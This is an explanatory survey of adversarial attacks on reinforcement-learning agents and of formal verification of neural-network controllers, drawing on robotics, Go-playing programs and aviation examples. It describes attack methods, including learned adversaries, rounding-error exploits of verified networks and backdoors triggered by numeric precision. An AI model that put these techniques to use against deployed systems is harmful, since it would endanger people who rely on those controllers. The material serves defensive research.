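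A gradient search can miss a weakness even in a tiny network. One example is the faulty version of the two-neuron policy from the single-decision proofs, with the margin m = h₁ − 5h₂. The true readings are x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, and each can be off by up to 0.1. At the true readings, the input to h₂ is exactly zero, so the neuron is off and the gradient depends only on h₁. The attack therefore lowers x₁ to 0.8 and raises x₂ to 0.2, where the margin is 0.6, and taking more steps leads to the same point. But when the readings are x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.2, the margin is −0.2 and the robot drives towards the obstacle. A search that starts from random readings within the allowed error finds this failure about half the time.

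Computing gradients requires access to the network, but *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes damaging attacks by adversaries who could see only the agent's actions and rewards.

### The state-adversarial decision process

In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process to describe attacks that last a whole run. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set B(s) of readings that the attacker may substitute for the true state s. Usually B(s) contains every reading in which each number differs from the true one by at most ε. The attacker is a function h that picks a reading h(s) from B(s). The agent chooses its action based on h(s), but the environment continues from the true state s.

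Zhang and colleagues also showed that the damage depends on how far a false reading can change the policy's action probabilities. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct a constant in their bound and state it as

J(π) − J_wc(π) ≤ 2 r_max / (1 − γ)² · E[D(s)]

Here J_wc is the return under the best possible attacker, and r_max is the largest absolute reward. D(s) is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack. If the delivery robot turns with probability 0.9 on the true reading and 0.7 on the false one, D is 0.2. E averages over the states the agent visits when not attacked.

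The state-adversarial regularizer adds an estimate of D, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training loss, so the agent learns to act similarly on similar readings. The bound justifies this term but gives only a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the return by more than 200. The factor in front of E[D] is 20,000, so the bound is informative only if D averages less than 1%.

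Acting consistently is also not enough if the plan is fragile. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) give the example of two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. An agent with clear vision should take the narrow bridge, but in fog the wide one may be better. To learn this, the agent has to consider how false readings could harm it later in the run.

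### Training against a learned attacker

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early form of adversarial training in which Behzadan and Munir (2017) periodically added perturbed states to the stored experiences from which a Q-learning agent learns. Li and colleagues describe the resulting robustness as limited.

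Later methods train the attacker by reinforcement learning. When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process in which it observes the true state, chooses a false reading and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) alternates between training the attacker against a fixed agent and training the agent against a fixed attacker. In a variant, PA-ATLA, the attacker chooses a target action for the agent, and a gradient method searches for a false reading that induces it. This makes the attacker's task much easier when the observation is an image with thousands of pixels.

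Alternating training roughly doubles the number of environment steps, and in practice the two sides may never reach the equilibrium that the theory describes. Nakanishi and colleagues compared it with the plain regularizer on four simulated walking tasks. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, alternating training gave a better worst score on three tasks. With SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, the regularizer did better on three.

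### Estimating the worst case from ordinary runs

WocaR-RL dispenses with the attacker. It uses bound propagation to find the set A_adv(s) of actions that some false reading in state s could induce, and learns a second value function that assumes the worst of them will follow:

Q_wc(s, a) = r + γ min Q_wc(s′, a′)

where a′ ranges over A_adv(s′). If false readings could make the robot go left, worth 80, or right, worth 5, the next state counts as 5. The agent then favours actions whose worst-case value is high, which in principle allows it to prefer the wide bridge.

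*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) introduces CAR-DQN, which trains a Q-learning network by minimizing an approximation of the largest error in its value estimates in the neighbourhood of each state. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which can be small even when the errors at a few readings are large, and an attacker will pick those readings.

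VALT, a method by Nakanishi and colleagues, uses the agent's value estimates to find harmful readings, so it needs no separate attacker or extra environment steps. On one task it trained for 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for PPO with alternating training.

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) use a method called Advis to reweight runs that the agent has already completed. They multiply each run's return by the ratio of the run's probability under attack to its probability without one. If an attack would halve the probability of the agent's action at three steps, the run counts one-eighth as much. They apply the method to short stretches because the ratio becomes extremely small or large over long runs.

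### Does robustness cost ordinary performance?

Zhang and colleagues point out that a state-adversarial process may have no single policy that is best in every state, which suggests a conflict between robustness and ordinary reward. Li and colleagues argue that this conflict is almost always avoidable. They exclude states in which a permitted false reading would change the best action, and prove that in the remaining process, the policy that is best without attack is also best under attack. They add that the excluded states are extremely rare in complex tasks.

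The excluded states can be the most important ones for safety. Suppose the delivery robot may enter the lane only when the gap exceeds 8 metres, and its range sensor can be off by up to 0.1 metres. Gaps of 7.95 and 8.05 metres call for different actions but may produce the same reading. Gaps within 0.1 metres of the threshold make up only 1% of a 20-metre lane, but the second robot passes through them on every approach, and an adversary could wait there.

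Whether a defence appears to lower performance when there is no attack depends on which undefended agent it is compared with. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Li and colleagues' defended agent scored 5,053 without an attack and undefended PPO scored 5,048, so the defence did not appear to lower performance. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, undefended SAC scored 10,985 without an attack, and their best defence reduced this to 6,027. Undefended SAC fell to −51 under attack. The fastest ways of running may be inherently fragile. If so, defending PPO would lower its score little because it had never learned to run that way.

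### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

The table covers four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d two and Ant four, and agents score mainly by moving forward. Each cell gives the score without an attack and the lowest average score under any attack tried. ε is the largest change allowed in any one reading. RaC is a family of methods from Andam and colleagues' paper on regularization. For each task, the table shows the VALT variant and the RaC variant that scored highest under their most damaging attacks.

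| Task | ε | No defence (PPO) | CAR-PPO, Li and colleagues | VALT, Nakanishi and colleagues | RaC, Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 → −213 | 5,053 → 4,860 | 6,027 → 4,647 | 4,983 → 4,802 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 → 79 | 3,566 → 1,990 | 3,297 → 3,212 | 2,617 → 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,622 → 336 | 4,755 → 4,303 | 5,604 → 4,981 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 → −3,107 | 5,029 → 3,099 | 6,719 → 2,757 | not tested |

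The defences clearly help. On HalfCheetah, all three kept at least three-quarters of their ordinary score under attack, while undefended PPO ended below zero. But the columns can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different learning algorithms, training lengths and attacks. VALT's result on Hopper is largely due to SAC, which kept 2,979 of its 3,199 points without any defence. In the same study, the 2020 regularizer beat VALT on two tasks, where its worst scores were 5,180 on Walker2d (using SAC) and 3,196 on Ant (using PPO).

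RaC stands for "robustness as a constraint". Two of its three variants cap the loss an attack may cause, for example at 20% of the ordinary return, and raise the weight λ whenever the estimated loss exceeds the cap. The estimate comes from sampled runs and leaves out some terms of the theoretical bound, so the agent can break the constraint. The Hopper agent in the table, trained with a 20% tolerance, lost 43% under the strongest attack.

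Andam and colleagues also prove bounds that explain why combining defences works. The loss under attack is at most the WocaR-RL term plus a multiple of D, so reducing only the first term does not limit the second. Adding the regularizer to WocaR-RL raised the worst score on Walker2d from 185 to 4,444.

### Six attacks or 2,328

In their paper on Advis, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent. By their count, earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. Each attacker is trained by reinforcement learning with its own settings, such as a learning rate, and poor settings produce a weak attacker.

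In one experiment, researchers ran 432 configurations of PA-AD, the attack used in PA-ATLA, against six defences. The strongest 5% of configurations against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. An agent can therefore look robust simply because the attacks were tuned on a different agent. In a separate test with another attack, random searches over 7 to 56 settings never found a stronger attack than the full grid of 432 did.

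When the paper ranked five agents by mean or median score over the 432 attackers, the top agent was one that failed catastrophically against some of them. The paper recommends ranking agents by their minimum score or their average score against the most damaging few per cent of attackers.

Published scores for WocaR-RL show how unstable these evaluations are. Its worst score on HalfCheetah is 2,270 in Li and colleagues' table, 1,566 in Nakanishi and colleagues', and −89 in both papers by Andam and colleagues, which use the same baseline figures. Andam and colleagues ran WocaR-RL without its usual regularizer, so the −89 does not fairly represent the published method. With the regularizer restored, their score is 4,397. The remaining differences could come from training, the simulator version or the attackers.

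Both papers by Andam and colleagues summarize each attack by the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest quarter of the episode scores. An agent that fell in one episode out of five under the strongest attack could therefore get the same score as one that never fell. This is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but a safety engineer would look first at the lowest scores.

Attack experiments can test systems that are too large for closed-loop proofs. The Ant agent receives 111 readings, compared with the 12 state variables of the quadrotor that reachability tools verified in 2026. The experimenter needs a simulator but no equations of motion. Running the full set of attackers takes about 1,382 processor-hours per agent and task, and they may still miss the true worst case.

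### Training with provable bounds

Certified training minimizes a proven limit on the damage instead of the damage one attack causes. For a Q-learning agent, RADIAL-RL uses interval bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the value of the chosen action and an upper bound on the value of every other action over all permitted readings. It then trains the network to separate these bounds. If the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, no permitted reading can change the decision.

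Set-based reinforcement learning passes a set of possible readings through the policy and penalizes the size of the resulting set of actions. This kind of training produced the navigation policy that CORA verified far faster than its ordinarily trained counterpart. With either method, a verifier still has to check the finished policy, but the check is more likely to succeed.

Li and colleagues attacked and certified agents that play Atari games from images. The attacker could change each pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The last column gives the share of frames in which bound propagation proved that no such change could alter the agent's action.

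| Game | Training | No attack | Worst attack | Frames certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | ordinary (average error) | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| Pong | CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 98.5% |
| Freeway | mean squared error | 21.8 | 21.7 | 0% |
| Freeway | CAR-DQN | 33.3 | 33.2 | 98.1% |
| BankHeist | ordinary (average error) | 1,326 | 0 | 0% |
| BankHeist | CAR-DQN | 1,356 | 1,357 | 96.9% |
| RoadRunner | CAR-DQN, hardest sample only | 25,160 | 24,540 | 0.7% |
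| RoadRunner | CAR-DQN | 49,500 | 48,050 | 94.7% |

The "hardest sample only" RoadRunner agent learned from just the experience with the largest error in each batch. It lost 2.5% of its score under attack and the fully trained agent lost 2.9%, so the attack scores alone give no reason to trust one more than the other. But the certificate covers only 0.7% of the "hardest sample only" agent's frames. Either the bounds are loose and the agent is robust, or the two attacks missed its weaknesses. We can't tell which from this experiment, and the same is true of the Freeway agent trained on mean squared error.

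A high certified share can also leave many decisions in an episode uncertified. At 94.7%, a false image might change the action in about 53 of an episode's 1,000 decisions, and the attacker can wait for the most damaging one. To support a safety claim, an analysis must also follow the possible consequences of those changed actions, as TASC does for driving agents.

CAR-DQN has two versions. One uses PGD to search for the worst reading during training, which gives a lower limit on the largest error. The other uses interval bounds, which give an upper limit. Li and colleagues found that the PGD version was less robust on Atari and did particularly badly on certification. Wu and colleagues found that standard adversarial training gave their driving agents no meaningful certificate and often lowered the agents' ordinary reward.

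On these games, certified agents lost little or no ordinary score. Results elsewhere were less favourable. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL-RL lost under 1% of its score to the 2,328 attackers, but its ordinary score was 4,054, compared with 4,903 for the plain regularizer. On Hopper and Walker2d, its score fell to 859 and 543 under attack, despite training on proven bounds. Those bounds cover one decision at a time, and small permitted changes in a walking machine's actions can add up until it falls.

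### Robust learning and domain randomization

When the uncertainty lies in the environment rather than the readings, robust learning looks for the policy with the best worst case over a set M of possible environments:

max over π of min over P ∈ M of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Finite models with known probability ranges can be solved exactly, as model checkers do for robust decision processes. For a walking robot, researchers approximate the inner minimum by training an adversary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues (2017) let a second agent push the robot with limited forces and trained the two in turn. Nakanishi and colleagues describe the resulting policies as robust in experiments but without theoretical guarantees. ISAACS also trains an adversary, then adds a proof at run time. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy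 Optimization* (2025) is part of related work that trains agents against interference with their actions.

Domain randomization replaces the minimum in the max-min objective with an average. Each training episode draws properties such as mass and friction at random, so the policy has to work under many of them. Suppose a fast policy for the delivery robot scores 100 on a dry floor and 20 on a wet one, while a slow policy scores 80 on both. If 5% of the training floors are wet, the fast policy averages 96, so randomization favors it, while the max-min objective selects the slow policy. Randomization would favor the slow policy only if more than a quarter of the floors were wet, so the robot's caution depends on the training distribution the engineer chooses.

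Newer methods search for difficult cases automatically. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one method that learns which parameter values to sample and another, M2TD3, that uses gradients to search for the worst values in the permitted range.

All these methods require the engineer to specify the range of environments or the strength of the adversary in advance. Training a policy on friction between 0.5 and 1.0 gives no evidence of how it will perform at 0.3. A wider range or a stronger adversary makes the policy safer only up to a point, because a very strong adversary can make the task impossible, and then the agent learns nothing. Nakanishi and colleagues saw this on Ant when every training observation was attacked. Mixing attacked and ordinary observations in equal parts generally worked well.

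Like robust learning, a formal proof needs a stated disturbance set, but it guarantees that the policy handles every disturbance in that set. Robust learning can train a controller for a machine that no verifier can handle, and the controller may be excellent, but training doesn't show whether the adversary found the worst case.

### Opponents that play by the rules

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues justify their grid-world experiment by arguing that adversarial training, robust learning and detection do not suit every disturbance, particularly moving adversaries. This is partly right. An agent that tolerates small errors in its range readings may still mishandle a real second robot, and a detector of false readings will not flag that robot because the readings are correct. However, researchers can also train the agent against moving opponents.

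In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoids that had learned two-player games by playing against copies of themselves. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% of the runner's training time. The new blocker won 86% of the games by collapsing on the floor in odd positions instead of blocking. The runner lost its balance even though its path was clear.

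The blocker exploited the runner's view of it and could not alter the runner's inputs directly. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won nearly every game. Further training made the runner resistant to this blocker, but repeating the attack produced a new blocker that beat the retrained runner.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human and examines many possible continuations before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of the games at settings where KataGo is superhuman, although it plays poorly by ordinary standards. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the opponent captures it. Human experts learned the strategy and beat KataGo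 without a computer's help. More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training a new attacker against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-constructed ring positions | 91% |
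| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different network architecture (vision transformer) | 78% |

The defended programs resisted the attacks used in their training. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the programs had learned to recognize particular examples, and the underlying error remained.

Go should favour the defender because the rules are exact, the simulator is perfect and the agent sees the whole board. The failures therefore cannot come from modelling errors or bad sensors. A drone that has to avoid other drones has none of these advantages. A game solver can't replace attack experiments in Go, because backward analysis would have to account for about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. No current method could verify the system, but every attack experiment showed definitively that it was not robust.

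### Detecting an attack

A detector checks for signs of interference without changing the policy. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues (2017) train a second network to predict the next image from earlier images and actions. The detector feeds both the predicted and the received image to the policy and raises an alarm if the resulting action probabilities differ by more than a threshold. The agent can then act on the predicted image. This works for a brief attack, but as an attack continues, each prediction depends more on earlier predictions or on images that the attacker may have altered.

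Geometry-based detectors do not rely on prediction. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) approximates the policy's loss around each observation by a quadratic function. This function tends to have an unusual shape around images that an attacker has altered to cause a wrong decision, and the detector uses a cut-off to separate usual shapes from unusual ones. It works without information about which attack produced the image.

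Every such threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings. If the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second, a 30-second crossing involves 300 decisions, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95%. To limit false alarms to one crossing in a hundred, the rate per decision has to fall to about 1 in 30,000. Raising the threshold that far also lets more attacks through, and a single missed attack may be enough for the attacker to succeed.

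Some attacks are undetectable in principle. An attacker who controls everything the robot senses could feed it a realistic simulation of an ordinary crossing that responds correctly to its commands. The readings would then have exactly the same distribution as in a normal run. Any detector that relies on them would raise an alarm equally often with and without the attack, so it would do no better than chance.

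Franzmeyer and colleagues (2024) call these illusory attacks and also study weaker versions, which change the distribution of complete histories only slightly. If d is the total variation distance between attacked and normal histories, then for every detector

P(alarm | attack) ≤ P(alarm | no attack) + d

With d = 0.05 and false alarms in 1% of crossings, no detector can catch more than 6% of the attacks. The limit does not apply if the robot has a source of information that the attacker can't reach, such as a separate bumper switch, because the detector can then check the robot's other information against it.

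The attacker in this example needs far more control than one who can shift each reading by up to ε. A small ε restricts which illusions are possible. A proof can cover all errors up to ε, including undetected ones, and a detector can look for larger errors, so the two defences complement each other. Detectors also work with camera images and large networks without a model of the robot's motion. Unlike a proof, a detector tested on known attacks may miss new ones.

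An alarm also needs a safe response. As with a shield, there may be none left once the delivery robot has entered the lane. The engineer would have to ensure that a safe fallback exists whenever an alarm could sound, allowing for the detection delay, and that the fallback doesn't depend on the corrupted sensor. Even if the fallback always works, an attacker who learns to trigger the alarm can keep the robot out of the lane indefinitely.

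## What proofs leave uncovered in deployed agents

A proof covers every disturbance in its stated set, including those no attacker tried. But it applies to equations, while the delivery robot runs on a processor that rounds numbers, in a building the engineer has described only roughly. Several of the documented cases below come from conventional software and aircraft because few learned controllers with proofs have entered service.

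### Rounding that undoes a proof

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the standard 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, but it gives 1 when the computer subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ before adding 1.

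Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to attack image classifiers. They darkened each image until a complete verifier, MIPVerify, could only just certify that no small change to the pixels would alter the classification. Then they used the verifier to find the permitted image that came closest to being misclassified, and added random changes of about 0.0000002 to its pixels. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network. The table shows how often they found a misclassification that the verifier had ruled out.

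| Implementation | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Processor, default method | 3 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Graphics card, standard convolution | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Graphics card, Winograd (faster, less precise) | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

These attacks need a margin close to zero. The two-neuron policy from the single-decision proofs has a margin of at least 0.15, more than a million times the typical rounding error of a network that small. But Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a policy for sensor errors of 0.1 and claiming safety only up to 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because somebody who supplies the network can design it to magnify the rounding errors.

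Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks of that kind. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and switches the network to wrong answers when the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. This reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. On one graphics-card setup, a network worked normally when it received ten images at a time but failed when it received one, because the batch size changed the order of the additions. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested found the backdoor triggered by precision or the hardest one triggered by order. That last backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, although at least one permitted order of addition would trigger it.

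The attacker has to control the network's weights, so this attack is a greater concern for a company that buys a policy from a supplier than for one that trains its own. If a company trains its own policy, ordinary rounding is the more likely problem.

A verifier can avoid rounding mismatches between the proof and the deployed agent by modelling the agent's computation exactly, with the same precision, rounding and order of operations. The engineer then has to fix the processor, software library and batch size, and repeat the proof whenever one of them changes. This method does not work on the many graphics cards that add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Engineers can instead restrict the network's weights and signals to coarsely spaced values, so that every implementation rounds to the same answer, but researchers know less about training and verifying such networks than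 about ordinary ones.

The organizers of the 2026 verification competition had to decide what counts as a counterexample when different computers give different results. In earlier years, they accepted inputs that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that the input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and that the organizers run it on one fixed software version. If the output misses the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that reported "holds". The result in borderline cases still depends on which software the organizers choose.

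### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they have bugs. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain planted inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find and ran four verifiers on the networks. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou all wrongly reported proofs of properties that the planted inputs violate.

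α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made mistakes because both relied on a software library that mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of values with their averages. The library assumed that the blocks never overlapped or had gaps between them, and when they did, it returned wrong bounds without warning. Competition organizers usually detect a false "holds" when another tool produces a counterexample, but two tools that share a library can make the same error. The developers have fixed the pooling error. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

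In 2026, the organizers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, and one each from α,β-CROWN and CORA. Agate, an early prototype, had 955. Five of the 13 tools had none. These counts include faulty counterexamples as well as false proofs.

Instead of trusting the verifier, an engineer can require a proof that a much simpler program checks. For the two-neuron policy, the verifier must show that no reading in the box gives a margin of zero or less. In the case where h₂ is on, the margin is 3.25 − 2.25x₁ − 4.25x₂. The proof of this case consists of two multipliers, 2.25 for the limit x₁ ≤ 1 and 4.25 for the limit x₂ ≤ 0.2. Multiplying and adding gives

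2.25x₁ + 4.25x₂ ≤ 2.25 + 0.85 = 3.1

so the margin is at least 0.15. The checker repeats this arithmetic and doesn't search for anything. A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to produce proofs that a checker can verify, and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that 113 properties held, and its proofs contained 1.46 million cases. The checker rejected 77 cases, spread over 16 properties. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts on those 16 properties were correct despite the flaws in its proofs.

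Proofs can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports cutting their size by 37% to 82% on average, with 7% to 20% more running time. Isac and colleagues had to turn off some of Marabou's shortcuts because they had not yet written code to record them in the proof. The method in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) lets any verifier first search a simplified network, and starts producing a proof only once the property is known to hold there.

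*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker must be reliable too, ideally with its own proof of correctness. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker that uses exact arithmetic inside a theorem prover. It runs more slowly than the unverified checker, and its proof of correctness was not yet finished. Even a perfect checker only confirms a statement about the exact mathematical network, which doesn't cover rounding errors in the deployed one.

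### Motion that differs from the model

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, in June 1996. It reused guidance software from Ariane 4, in which engineers had left one number conversion without overflow protection because their analysis showed the value could not get too large. The analysis was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the value overflowed and the guidance computers shut down. The analysis was an engineering argument about conventional software, but a machine-checked proof based on Ariane 4's trajectory would not have covered Ariane 5 either.

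Runtime monitoring can detect such a mismatch. Take the cart that stays within 0.5 metres of the centre as long as no push exceeds 0.1 metres. After each step, a monitor computes

d = x′ − 0.8x

This is the push the cart must have received if the model is right. A value above 0.1 shows that an assumption has failed, whether because of a strong gust or a worn motor.

The monitor detects a violation only after it has happened. Suppose the cart is at 0.5 metres and the track ends at 0.6. A push of 0.15 takes it to 0.55, where a fallback controller still has room to act. A push of 0.25 takes it to 0.65, and the alarm comes too late. An engineer who relies on monitoring must therefore leave a margin for the first violation, which makes the agent more cautious in normal operation. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method derives monitors from a proved model, along with a proof that the safety result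 applies to the real run while the monitor's conditions hold.

### Disturbances outside the stated set

On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people aboard both. Both aircraft carried TCAS, the standard collision-avoidance system, which told the passenger jet to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. An air traffic controller who did not know this told the passenger jet to descend, and its crew obeyed. The advisories would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them.

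Nobody had proved TCAS safe in the sense of the formula, but even a proof would not have applied here if it assumed that pilots follow instructions. Widening the disturbance set to include pilots who do the opposite of what they are told would address this, but it can make a proof infeasible. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, for example, no tool covered every acceleration the pilot might choose.

Even when a wider set allows a proof, the agent performs worse. In the lane example, raising the second robot's assumed top speed from 2 to 3 metres per second increases the required gap from 8 to 12 metres, so the delivery robot waits longer even if no robot ever drives that fast. If the set grows beyond what the policy can withstand, as happened with the cart when pushes reached 0.13 metres, no proof exists, and the engineer needs a stronger policy or a wider track.

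### A property that leaves something out

In September 1993, an Airbus A320 overran a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. Deploying the braking systems in the air would be catastrophic, so the designers had the software wait for evidence of a landing. It allowed reverse thrust only when there was weight on both main landing gears. It allowed the spoilers, panels that press the aircraft onto the runway, only when there was weight on both gears or the wheels were turning fast. The aircraft touched down on one side first and its wheels skidded on the water, so the systems deployed about nine seconds late.

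The property "never deploy in the air" held throughout. Checking a second property, "deploy promptly on the ground", would have exposed the problem, but no controller can satisfy both if its sensors cannot distinguish being in the air from being on the ground. The designers would have had to add sensors or accept a small risk of violating one of the properties.

The grid-world agent that avoided every collision and never reached its goal is a harmless example of the same mistake. Engineers extend their lists of properties by studying accidents, running simulations and asking pilots or operators. This takes expert time, and no verifier can prove that the list is complete.

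### What collision avoidance in service uses

The ACAS Xu networks are the most familiar test case in neural-network verification, but airliners do not use them. Airliners carry TCAS II, which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a successor, ACAS X, which takes its advisories from numerical tables.

Its developers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, with assumed probabilities for how pilots and aircraft behave. Working backward, they compute a table of the expected cost of every advisory in every situation, counting both collisions and unnecessary alerts as costs. In flight, the computer estimates the situation from noisy measurements and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. Reinforcement learning uses the same mathematics, but here the model is known in advance and computing the table doesn't require a neural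 network. Researchers trained the ACAS Xu networks to compress such tables from gigabytes to a few megabytes.

The developers tested ACAS X in flight and in simulations of a very large number of encounters, drawn from statistical models of recorded air traffic. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) also searched for the most probable sequences of pilot behaviour and sensor noise that end in a near collision, a method they call adaptive stress testing. Like other attack experiments, this method can reveal failures but not rule them out.

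Jeannin and colleagues (2015) used a theorem prover to derive the conditions under which an advisory is safe in a simplified model of the aircraft's continuous motion. They compared these conditions with the advisories in a version of the tables and found disagreements. Developers can check these cases for defects, though not every disagreement is one, since the tables are designed to accept some risk in exchange for fewer false alarms and can correct an advisory later. The proof covers the conditions in the simplified model, while confidence in the complete system comes mainly from simulation and flight testing.

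### Learned agents in the X-62A

In September 2023, a learned agent flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, announced the flights in April 2024. The aircraft flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

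Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off at any time, but DARPA reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft was built for testing experimental flight controls, and it can disengage them and return to its normal F-16 system when they exceed preset limits. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to closer encounters in stages. It changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights.

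None of these protections depends on understanding the neural network, so they suit a policy that changes between flights. They act as a human and mechanical shield, with the same limits as other shields. The safety pilot must recognize the danger in time, and a safe manoeuvre must still exist when the pilot takes over. The clean record covers a few flights under controlled conditions, with a cooperative opponent who also wanted to avoid a collision. Even if the 21 flights had all been independent safe tests of one unchanged agent, the zero-failure bound would still allow a failure rate of up to 13% per flight at 95% confidence.

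### What aviation regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist a crew or work alongside one under human oversight. Developers must freeze the trained model before approval, so an agent that keeps learning in flight does not qualify. The guidance deals with supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA published a first proposal for formal rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

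EASA treats formal methods as one way to show that a model is stable, meaning that small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. It studied this with Collins Aerospace in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023). Their test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Sensor noise should change the estimate only slightly, and stronger signs of wear should never raise it. Verifiers can check both requirements for whole ranges of inputs.

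The bearing network is a verified component only in a narrow sense. It makes predictions for maintenance staff and doesn't control anything, so these proofs don't require a model of an aircraft's motion. A regulator who accepts them as evidence of stability still needs evidence that the training data were suitable and that the maintenance procedure tolerates wrong estimates. In the X-62A, by contrast, a learned policy controls the aircraft, with conventional protection around it.

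### Cameras, memory and several agents

Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that makes learned robot policies useful also seems to limit confidence in them. Camera images are a clear example. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns networks that recognize indoor objects in images of 32 by 56 pixels while the camera moves slightly. The example ranges are a movement of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, far less than the vibration of a driving robot.

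Training networks to be verifiable makes them easier to verify but less accurate. On a 200-class image task, state-of-the-art networks trained this way classify 41% to 42% of images correctly, and verifiers can certify about 28%. Even with this training, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 verification problems on such networks within 1,000 seconds each.

A range of pixel values also describes real disturbances poorly, because fog or a new poster on the wall changes many pixels in a coordinated way. Another benchmark therefore connects an image generator to a digit classifier, and the task is to prove that the classifier is right for every distorted image the generator can produce from a range of settings. The proof holds only for distortions that the generator has learned to imitate.

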